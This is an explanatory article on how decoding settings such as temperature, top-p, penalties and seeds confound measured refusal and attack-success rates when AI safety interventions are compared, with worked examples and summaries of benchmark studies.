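# Decoding settings as a hidden confound in comparisons of AI safety interventions

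## Decoding settings and how safety rates are measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one. The decoding settings, which control how those probabilities become text, are temperature, top-k, top-p, penalties, a length limit and a random seed. Whoever runs the model chooses them, usually long after training, and the same model can refuse a harmful request under some settings and answer it under others. This matters for AI safety because much of the field's evidence comes from comparisons in which a team sends harmful requests to the same model with and without an added protection, then reports how much less often the protected version fails.

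Suppose a team runs the unprotected model at temperature 1, which samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the protected model at temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token. Out of 100 harmful requests, the unprotected model refuses 88 and the protected model refuses all 100. The protection may have caused all 12 extra refusals or none of them, because changing the temperature from 1 to 0 can produce a gap of that size on its own.

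### From scores to tokens

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and temperature enters as a divisor. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard form, which in slightly different notation is

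pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of opening the response to a harmful request, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. If the refusal token leads by 2 logits, the formula gives odds of exp(2/T) to 1 in favour of refusing.

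| Temperature | Odds of refusal | Probability of refusal | Expected compliant openings in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 27 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | certain | 1 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, however small its lead. If all 100 requests in the team's test had this same two-logit lead, a protection that had no effect would still appear to raise refusals from about 88 to 100.

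Real requests are more complicated than this. A refusal can start with many different tokens, a response can start as a refusal and then comply or do the reverse, and the lead varies from request to request. A low temperature can also be less safe. When the compliance token leads by 2 logits, greedy decoding always complies, while sampling at temperature 1 refuses about 12% of the time.

The first token also affects all the later ones. The decoder appends each chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits from the longer text, so two responses that differ in their first token continue from different probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, traces how one differing token can lead a customer-support system to take a different action. When the request is harmful, one differing token may lead the model to answer instead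 of refusing.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) pictures the tokens' probabilities as pieces of a stick one unit long. Sampling throws a dart at the stick and takes the piece it hits, while greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. A low temperature makes the long pieces longer and the short ones shorter, and a high temperature makes their lengths more equal.

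The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. Software therefore treats temperature 0 as a special case and switches to greedy decoding. In vLLM, an engine for running language models, that switch also turns off top-k, top-p and min-p but leaves the penalties on. A team that reports "temperature 0, top-p 0.9" from vLLM has therefore run greedy decoding.

### Cut-offs, penalties, length and seed

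Three of the settings shorten the list of candidate tokens before the model samples one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, comes from Holtzman and colleagues. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the list grows when the probability is spread over more tokens. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for use at high temperatures.

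Hydari and Iqbal imagine a support agent choosing among four tokens: look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The first columns below give each token's probability at each temperature, and the last three show how many of the four tokens remain after each cut-off.

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Top-k = 2 | Top-p = 0.95 | Min-p = 0.15 |
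|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Top-k always excludes the token for denial, while top-p and min-p allow it again at temperature 2. This matters for safety testing because a dropped token has zero probability at that step, however many responses a tester draws. The cut-off can therefore block either a harmful answer or a refusal that would have begun with that token.

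The counts assume that the engine applies temperature before the cut-offs. *Sampling parameters*, a documentation page for one inference engine, lists that order, with penalties last. An engine that applied the cut-offs first would keep three tokens under both top-p and min-p in every row. Two teams whose engines use different orders could therefore enter identical values and sample from different distributions.

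A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to allow nearly greedy decoding without the loops that greedy decoding tends to fall into. The paper's version divides the logit of each token already used by a factor θ, with a suggested value of about 1.2. Dividing a negative logit by a factor greater than 1 moves it towards zero and makes the token more likely, so the usual implementations divide positive logits by θ and multiply negative ones by it.

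Hollows (2026) analyses a side effect of that repair in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the effect of the penalty. For example, if a token that has already appeared has a logit of 3 and a new token has a logit of 2, a penalty with θ at 1.3 lowers the first to about 2.3, which is still higher than the second. If 10 is added to every logit beforehand, the same penalty lowers the first token from 13 to 10, well below the second token's 12. Training does not fix where a model's logits sit relative to zero, so the same repetition penalty can be mild on one model and harsh on another.

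Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem because they subtract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the presence penalty as subtracting a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has already appeared, and the frequency penalty as subtracting an amount for each appearance. In vLLM, the repetition penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, whereas the presence and frequency penalties apply only to generated text. The wording of a harmful request can therefore change which tokens the repetition penalty penalizes in the reply.

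The maximum length caps the number of tokens in a response, and generation stops at that limit even if the answer is unfinished. The default in vLLM's sampling parameters is 16 tokens, which covers little more than the opening of an answer.

A seed is the starting value for the pseudo-random number generator used to sample tokens. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, and with the computation held fixed, sampling gives the same response again. A different seed may give a different one. Hydari and Iqbal stress how much variation can remain when the seed is fixed. Commercial servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the logits very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which of them leads. This can happen even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), which removes only the deliberate randomness.

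Two evaluations that both use "default settings" may still decode differently, because defaults differ between tools. According to *Generation*, the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library, the library decodes greedily unless someone switches sampling on. With sampling on, the temperature is 1 and top-k is 50, unless the model's own configuration file has other values. In vLLM, the sampling parameters default to temperature 1 with no cut-off. The team in the opening example could have produced its mismatch just by running one model in each tool with the defaults. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, name greedy decoding and nucleus sampling as the two configurations that evaluators commonly use, so both settings in that mismatch are ordinary practice.

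### From a request to a rate

To measure a safety rate, researchers send a set of harmful requests to a system, a judge labels each response, and the researchers turn the labels into a percentage. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the response as R = L(P; φ), where P is the request, L is the system, and φ is its configuration, including the temperature, the decoding scheme, the maximum number of tokens and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's text). The judge J takes the response and the request and returns 1 if the system failed and 0 otherwise.

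The notation is useful mainly because it shows φ explicitly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the system as having failed. Although people speak of "the model's" ASR, the judge examines only text that the model and φ produced together, and a different φ could have produced a different text.

The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple rule, such as a search for stock refusal phrases. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it is meant to apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's usage policy. The judge can misapply that standard. For example, a rule that searches for apologies will count a response as safe even if it apologises and then supplies the harmful material. A language model used as a judge has its own temperature and length limit, which should also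 be included in the description of the test.

Refusal rates and ASRs don't always add up to 100%, although researchers often treat them as if they do. A response can be a refusal, harmful, or neither, such as an evasive generality or the incoherent text that very high temperatures tend to produce. If a change of settings turns some harmful answers into nonsense, a competent judge will record a lower ASR while the refusal rate stays the same. The two rates do add up to 100% in the two-token example, because every response there either refuses or complies. In a real test, researchers have to state which rate they measured.

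Researchers also have to say how many responses they drew per request. A single-response rate is an ASR computed from one response per request. An any-of-K rate is computed from K responses per request, and counts a failure if at least one of them is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first "one-shot" and write it as the probability that J(R) = 1 for a single draw. They call the second "Top-1" and write it as the probability that the largest of K such verdicts equals 1.

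Suppose a tester draws five responses to each of 100 requests, and six of the requests yield one harmful response each while the other 94 yield none. The any-of-5 rate is 6%. Only 6 of the 500 responses were harmful, so a tester who drew one response per request would expect a rate of 1.2%. The 1.2% rate applies when someone asks once, and the 6% rate applies when someone can ask five times and keep the worst reply. Under greedy decoding the two rates should match, since all five responses would be the same apart from the small numerical shifts described above. Under sampling, the any-of-K rate rises as K grows.

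### Guard layers, safety fine-tunes and confounds

The safety intervention in a comparison of this kind is usually a guard layer or a safety fine-tune. A guard layer is a separate classifier or rule that screens prompts or responses without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. A safety fine-tune is further training of those weights, meant to make the model safer. Neither is a decoding setting. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, likewise separates decoding, which happens while the model is running, from alignment by training. Some of the methods it covers do use decoding to make a model safer, and for those the decoding method is the intervention under test.

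Guard layers and fine-tunes act at different points in the generation process. A guard that screens prompts can block a request before the model produces any tokens, so decoding settings don't affect the outcome for that request. A guard that screens responses works on the decoder's output and doesn't change the model's logits, so temperature still affects how many harmful drafts reach it.

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, and a fine-tune widens the refusal token's lead from 2 logits to 4. At temperature 1, this raises the probability of refusal from 0.88 to 0.98. Halving the original model's temperature to 0.5 also gives 0.98, because sampling divides the logits by the temperature, and 2 divided by 0.5 is 4. Someone who sees only the two refusal rates therefore can't tell whether the model was fine-tuned or sampled at a lower temperature.

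A confound is a difference between the compared arms, other than the intervention, that also changes the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues use an example from medicine, in which a trial follows patients on the standard treatment for three years and patients on a new drug for two. A larger share of the new-drug group is alive when follow-up ends, but this would be likely even if the drug were useless, since those patients had a year less in which to die. Recruiting more patients would only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. Medical researchers would consider it an elementary mistake not to follow both groups for the same length of time.

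In the opening example, temperature has the same role as the follow-up period. It differs between the arms, and it can change the number of refusals by itself. A confound must meet both conditions. If the team had run both models at temperature 1, temperature would not be a confound, though the team would have measured the difference only at that temperature. If the refusal token led by 15 logits on every request, a mismatch between temperatures 0 and 1 would barely change the number of refusals.

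The team can find out which case it is in by also testing the unprotected model at temperature 0. If that model refuses 95 of the 100 requests, 7 of the 12 extra refusals came with the change of temperature, and the protection accounts for the other 5, at least under greedy decoding. If it refuses only 88, the protection accounts for all 12. If it refuses all 100, the protection can't add any refusals on these requests under greedy decoding, and the team would have to test the protected model at temperature 1 to learn whether the protection helps there.

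## What theory predicts about settings and apparent safety gains

The team in the opening example could separate temperature from protection only by adding a run it had left out the first time. Some notation helps to show what such a run measures. Let R(m, s) be the harmful-response rate of model m under settings s, meaning the single-response rate the team would find with endless requests and a perfect judge. Write b for the baseline model, t for the treated model (the one with the guard layer or the fine-tune), s₀ for the baseline's settings and s₁ for the treated model's. The team reports R(t, s₁) − R(b, s₀), where a negative number means fewer harmful responses. Adding and subtracting R(t, s₀) splits that change in two:

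R(t, s₁) − R(b, s₀) = [R(t, s₀) − R(b, s₀)] + [R(t, s₁) − R(t, s₀)]

The first bracket is the intervention's effect at the baseline's settings. The second is the change caused by moving the treated model to other settings. It is zero if s₁ and s₀ are the same, and otherwise it can be positive or negative. Suppose the baseline's rate is 20% and the treated model's is 15% under the same settings, a reduction of 5 points. The reported result then depends on the treated model's rate under the new settings.

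| Treated model's rate at s₁ | Intervention's effect at s₀ | Effect of the move | Reported change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −5 points | −7 points | −12 points | Gain inflated |
| 20% | −5 points | +5 points | 0 | Gain hidden |
| 26% | −5 points | +11 points | +6 points | Gain reversed |

In each case R(t, s₀) is missing, and measuring it takes one extra run of the treated model. The team could also run the baseline at s₁, as it did when it tested the unprotected model at temperature 0. That gives a different split, which uses the intervention's effect at the treated model's settings. Both splits add up to the reported change, but the intervention's share can be very different in each.

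The earlier fine-tune, which widens refusal's lead from 2 logits to 4, cuts the probability of a harmful response from 11.9% to 1.8% at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, both models always refuse. A team that samples the baseline at temperature 1 and decodes the fine-tune greedily will therefore report a fall of 11.9 percentage points. The fine-tune accounts for 10.1 of those points if both models are measured at temperature 1, and for none if both are decoded greedily. Both figures are correct, the first for a service that samples at temperature 1 and the second for one that decodes greedily. The team has to specify the decoding settings as part of choosing its estimand, the exact quantity it wants to estimate.

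### Confound, interaction and noise

The two figures differ because the size of the fine-tune's effect depends on the decoding settings, which is called an interaction. Running both arms under identical settings removes a confound but not an interaction, because the interaction is a property of the intervention. To learn the effect under other settings, the team has to run both arms under those settings too.

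Whether an intervention interacts with decoding settings can also depend on whether its effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. For example, a guard layer might catch half of all harmful drafts at any temperature. If the model behind it produces harmful drafts for 20% of requests at temperature 1 and 4% under greedy decoding, the guard removes 10 percentage points at temperature 1 and 2 under greedy decoding, a 50% reduction in both cases. A paper that reports only the percentage points makes the guard look five times as useful at temperature 1.

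Random noise is the part of a result that would change if the team drew fresh requests or fresh responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score over n independently drawn questions as

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the average score a model would get on a question over infinitely many attempts, and σ² is the variance of a single attempt's score. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while drawing K responses per question divides only the second term by K. In Miller's example, where x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, drawing two responses per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

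A mismatch in settings appears in neither term, because it shifts the average itself. In the first row of the table, the team reports a 12-point gain, but only 5 points are due to the intervention. With 100 requests per arm, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 21.5 points, which includes the true effect. With 10,000 requests per arm, it runs from about 11 to 13 points and excludes the true effect. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns systematic error, and the larger study improves only reliability.

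### Why refusal depends on the first few tokens

The two-token request is a useful simplification because the opening of a real response often determines whether a model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this in open models of that period. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to open its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its harmful-response rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

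Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and plain versions of each model at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment. This pattern explains why sampling matters so much. If a random draw misses the refusal opening, the model continues the response with probabilities that safety training barely changed. The researchers also trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, and its safety held up better when they varied the decoding settings.

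There are two proposed explanations for why safety training mainly changes the opening words of a response. One is that people who write training examples have no reason to write a response that starts to comply and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so once a refusal has started, its later words are already likely, and training has little effect on a probability that is already close to 1. With two possible tokens, the probability p of one changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as its logit lead over the other increases. That rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Most of the adjustment therefore goes to the opening words.

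The theorem assumes that the next token is nearly certain at later positions. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, in both refusals and harmful answers, but stayed well short of certainty. This evidence supports a weaker version of the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal concentrated at early positions that decays along the response.

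Training can change this pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but it presents a training design in which the model first assesses the request and then produces a decision token. The divergence from the untrained model peaks near that token and fades afterwards. Sampling should therefore matter most around the decision, wherever it falls in the response.

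### A steady average with unsteady answers

Temperature can change many individual answers without changing the average. This can happen with two requests, one where refusal leads by 2 logits and another where compliance leads by 2.

| Temperature | Harmful, request leaning towards refusal | Harmful, request leaning towards compliance | Average | Chance that two draws for one request disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
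| 0 (greedy decoding) | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50% | 21% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 50% | 39% |

The two requests are mirror images, so as the temperature rises, the probability of compliance increases for one by as much as it decreases for the other. The last column gives the expected flip rate, which is the share of requests whose label changes between two seeds. At temperature 2, nearly two in five requests would get a different label on a second try, but the average compliance rate doesn't show this effect because it stays the same at every temperature.

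Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding configurations on 100 harmful prompts. The single-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, the probability of a harmful response fell for many prompts, while more of the prompts that had started near zero moved slightly above it.

Real request sets are seldom so evenly balanced. If 90 of 100 requests lean towards refusal by 2 logits and 10 lean towards compliance by the same amount, the harmful-response rate is 10% under greedy decoding, 19.5% at temperature 1 and 31.5% at temperature 2. If the proportions are swapped, the rates are 90%, 80.5% and 68.5%. A higher temperature therefore makes the mostly safe model look worse and the mostly unsafe one look better. If a fine-tune turns the mostly unsafe model into the mostly safe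 one, the measured reduction in the harmful-response rate is 80 percentage points under greedy decoding, 61 at temperature 1 and 37 at temperature 2, even though both models are tested at the same settings in each comparison.

Miller works through a version with a continuous spread of questions, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!". Suppose the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 under greedy decoding, which rounds each probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If "correct" means "refused", lowering the temperature raises the refusal rate by about 8 percentage points without any intervention. When the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average stays at 1/2, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of each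 answer but can make the result depend more on which questions the test includes. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Raising the temperature does not always make output more varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that it does for a single choice with fixed logits, but may not for averages over many inputs or for whole texts. In the paper's counterexample, each text has two tokens, and the first is split 51% to 49% between two options. After the more likely option, the second token is also split 51% to 49%, while after the other option it is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely first option more common, so more texts reach the nearly even second choice, and over part of the temperature range the texts become more varied as the temperature falls. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether this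 matters in full-size models, but the possibility is a reason not to infer a safety rate at one temperature from rates at two others.

### When the same temperature means different things

A comparison can use temperature 1 in both arms and still not be like for like. Suppose a fine-tune multiplies every logit by 1.5. In the softmax formula,

exp(1.5z / T) = exp(z / (T / 1.5))

and the fine-tuned model at temperature 1 has exactly the same probabilities as the original at 0.67. Its effective temperature, meaning how random its output is in fact, is lower than the number in the settings file. On the request where refusal led by 2 logits, the lead is now 3, and the probability of compliance falls from 11.9% to 4.7%. Greedy output is unchanged, since multiplying by a positive number leaves the order of the tokens as it was.

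On this one request, the rescaling has the same effect as a fine-tune that adds 1 logit to refusal, because both give a lead of 3, but their effects differ across the mirrored pair.

| Model and temperature | Harmful, request leaning towards refusal | Harmful, request leaning towards compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, temperature 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50% |
| Original, temperature 0.67 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 50% |
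| All logits multiplied by 1.5, temperature 1 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 50% |
| 1 logit added to refusal, temperature 1 | 4.7% | 73.1% | 38.9% |

Rescaling raises the probability of whichever response the model already favored, including harmful compliance. Adding to the refusal logit makes refusal more likely for both requests. Greedy decoding would not show that improvement, because 1 logit is too little to overturn a lead of 2. An addition of 3 would change the greedy output for the second request to a refusal, which no positive temperature could do. Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes which token ranks highest.

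The two effects fit into one formula. If m is refusal's lead before a change to the model and m′ the lead afterwards, then

m′ = c·m + b

where c rescales the lead, as a change of temperature would, and b moves every request towards refusal or away from it. Both show up when engineers round a model's weights to save memory. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which rounding mostly shrank the leads of language models, with c below 1. In the study's own model, rounding to 4 bits left c at 1.01 and gave a b of −0.43, so that change was almost entirely a shift.

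Fine-tuned models differ in effective temperature. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained further on reasoning problems, and matched the two by entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. On one set of competition problems, the trained model needed a temperature of 0.9 to match the original's entropy at 0.6. The ratio of the two temperatures is 1.5, but matching average entropy doesn't prove that training multiplied every logit by the same amount.

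Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's entropy, and the size of the change varies. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning lowered entropy, as a lower temperature does, by an amount that depended on model size and family. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Arabic raised its entropy in every language tested. A standard correction therefore could not replace measuring the two models being compared.

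### A real gain or an artifact?

There is a good case for counting the fall from 11.9% to 4.7% as real. People who use the fine-tuned model at temperature 1 get fewer harmful answers to that request. Because the change is in the weights, it doesn't depend on later operators remembering to lower the temperature. An operator who sets the temperature to 1 because they need varied output, and who would never have chosen 0.67, has a safer model than before.

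The argument for calling the apparent safety gain an artifact is that the original model gives the same probabilities, with no training, when its temperature is set to 0.67 instead of 1. Fine-tuning also made the model more likely to comply with every request it already leaned towards complying with. If its developers claim that fine-tuning taught the model to recognise harmful requests, these numbers don't support that claim.

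How much of a safety gain to count depends on what is being estimated. A buyer choosing between two models at their default settings should count all of it. A researcher claiming that a training method improves refusal should first check whether a lower temperature gives the baseline the same improvement. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on mathematics and coding in *Beyond Distribution Matching*. Their new way of fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base scored 54.56% on a mathematics test, against 49.56% for the closest existing method. They then multiplied the rival model's logits by about 1.10, which is equivalent to lowering its temperature, so that its entropy matched that of their own model. Its score rose to 51.96%, closing 48% of the gap, and the same step closed 45% of the gap in coding. They conclude that their method's gain is not a by-product of sharper output, although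 lowering the temperature was enough to produce nearly half of it.

In other cases temperature achieves much less, because it can only flatten or sharpen the probability distribution a model already has. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to produce outputs that follow a target probability distribution, then tried to match that fit by adjusting only the temperature of the original models. Even with the best temperature picked for each prompt in hindsight, the original model fit the target less well than both fine-tuned variants for ten of the twelve models.

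Matching entropy can also overcorrect. Safety training may lower entropy because it makes the model put more probability on refusals. Raising the treated model's temperature until the entropies match would then cancel part of the benefit being measured. If researchers report the difference both at the same nominal temperature and at matched entropy, readers can see how much the result depends on this choice.

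### Offsetting changed weights with changed settings

Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, offers a test of how far settings can make up for altered weights. In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-4B to 3 bits and found that its effective temperature rose. At a nominal temperature of 0.6, the quantized model had the same average entropy as the original at 0.74. To check whether error in general would have this effect, they added random noise of the same size as the quantization error to the original's logits, and its effective temperature did not change.

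They then searched, without using marked answers, for the temperature and top-p that brought the 3-bit model's next-token probabilities closest to the original's. With these settings, the model scored 51% on a mathematics test, up from 34% with the settings its developer recommends for its quantized releases. The weights were the same in both runs, so attributing the 34% score to quantization alone would ignore the accuracy that better settings could recover.

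Quantization and temperature also interacted strongly. The original model scored between 95% and 96% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, while the 3-bit model scored 15%, 30% and 50%. Quantization lowered the score by about 80 points at the lowest temperature and 45 at the highest, and an evaluator who had tested only the original would not have seen that temperature mattered. Much of the loss came from responses that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and a higher temperature can break such loops. At a requested temperature of 1, where the model looped less, the new settings brought no improvement.

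Changing the settings could repair only part of the damage from quantization, because temperature and top-p can't reorder tokens. For most tokens, quantization kept the original model's first choice but spread the probability more widely, which calls for a lower temperature. For a small share, it changed the first choice, and a higher temperature helps by returning some probability to the token the original preferred. Those few tokens accounted for most of the error, so the search selected a temperature of about 1, even though the quantized model's probabilities were already more spread out than the original's. Matching entropy would have required a temperature below 0.6, where the 3-bit model's accuracy was falling. Two models can have equal average entropy and still behave very differently, so matching entropy in a safety comparison doesn't ensure that the conditions are matched.

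## Experiments on temperature, sampling cut-offs and penalties

In theory, changing the temperature can raise a model's harmful-response rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the model tends to comply with or refuse each request, and how strongly. In most published experiments on open models, the average rate changed by only a few percentage points, while the answers to individual requests changed much more.

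### Greedy decoding against temperature 0.7

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories that range from harassment to unqualified legal advice. The team trained a small language model on human labels to score each response as a refusal or a fulfilment, so the share of fulfilments is a single-response rate. For most of the 56 models they tested, they drew one response per instruction at temperature 0.7, with top-p at 1 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. They then repeated the test on six open models with greedy decoding.

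| Model | Fulfilled at temperature 0.7 | Fulfilled under greedy decoding | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 67% | 65% | −2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% | −3 |

Xie and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two made no significant difference. They also ran the temperature-0.7 test three times on 26 open models and found the effect of random sampling generally negligible. Other parts of the set-up had much larger effects. Leaving out the formatting tokens that mark the user's turn raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 14% to 44%, and a system prompt that stressed safety lowered Llama-3-70B's rate from 35% to 19%.

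Some of the changes in the table may be due to chance. If rerunning the same test changes the labels of a share f of n requests, and changes in each direction are equally likely, the difference between the two runs' averages has a standard deviation of √(f/n). With f at 10% and 440 requests, that is 1.5 percentage points, so a difference of up to about 3 points would be unremarkable and only Vicuna's 5-point change would stand out. With 100 requests, the threshold would rise to about 6 points.

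The four models that refused most instructions complied slightly more under greedy decoding, and the two that fulfilled most instructions complied slightly less. If this pattern is real, it is the opposite of what the simplest calculation predicts. That calculation assumes that a model favours either refusal or compliance by the same 2 logits on every request, in which case greedy decoding makes a mostly safe model look safer. The observed pattern would arise if models favoured their less common kind of answer by a smaller margin than their usual one. For example, a model might favour refusal by 10 logits on 78 of 100 requests and compliance by only 1.5 logits on the other 22. It would comply with 22% of the requests under greedy decoding, 19.7% at temperature 0.7 and 18% at temperature 1, because sampling would sometimes produce a refusal on the 22 requests but almost never produce compliance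 on the 78.

### How many individual answers change

A one-point rise in an average over 440 instructions means a net gain of about four fulfilled instructions, which could come from four changed answers or from 84, with 44 in one direction and 40 in the other. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, counted the individual changes. The study used 876 harmful requests from two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Top-p and top-k were off, there was no system prompt, and responses were limited to 512 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

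Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. These flip rates are lower when the temperature stays fixed and only the seed changes.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
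| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The models respond differently to the same change. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 roughly halves Llama's flip rate but barely moves Qwen3's.

The flips at temperature 0 are surprising, because greedy decoding should give the same response all five times. Llama gave five identical texts for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5 for only 17.6%. The differences probably come from small numerical shifts introduced by processing requests in batches.

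The judge also caused some of the flips. Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama, it did so for one of 643 such requests. If the judge were as inconsistent on all of Qwen2.5's responses as on those 154, it would give mixed labels for about 51 of the 876 requests, which is more than half of the 81 that flipped at temperature 0. The identical responses may not be typical, so 51 is a rough guess, but the flip rates at temperature 0 clearly reflect inconsistency in the judge as well as the model.

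The share of requests that flipped also depended on the choice of labels. Averaged over the four models, it was 24.9% with three labels. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, it fell to 11.4%, so more than half of the flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as compliance gave 17.8%.

Compliance did not rise steadily with temperature. Llama-3.1-8B complied least often, 3.0% of the time, at temperature 1, where its labels flipped most. Larsen suggests that sampling at this temperature may produce less coherent text that fails to answer the request. Hesitant compliance would also explain the low rate. Within each model, the requests that drew more compliance also had less stable labels, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since the label of a request the model nearly always refuses can vary little.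 Someone would have to read the responses at temperature 1 to tell which explanation is right.

Temperature affects the reliability of a benchmark that draws one response per request. A single response from Llama matched the majority label of five responses in 98.7% of cases under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.

### Why the average and the flip rate disagree

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied numerical precision as well as temperature. It tested nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations. The flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1, although average ASR often changed only modestly.

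As with the mirrored pair of requests, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but each one still counts towards the flip rate. *Sirius-Tiamat* credits Dutta and colleagues with the term "flips" for this effect in compressed language models, whose answers can change even when their accuracy stays the same.

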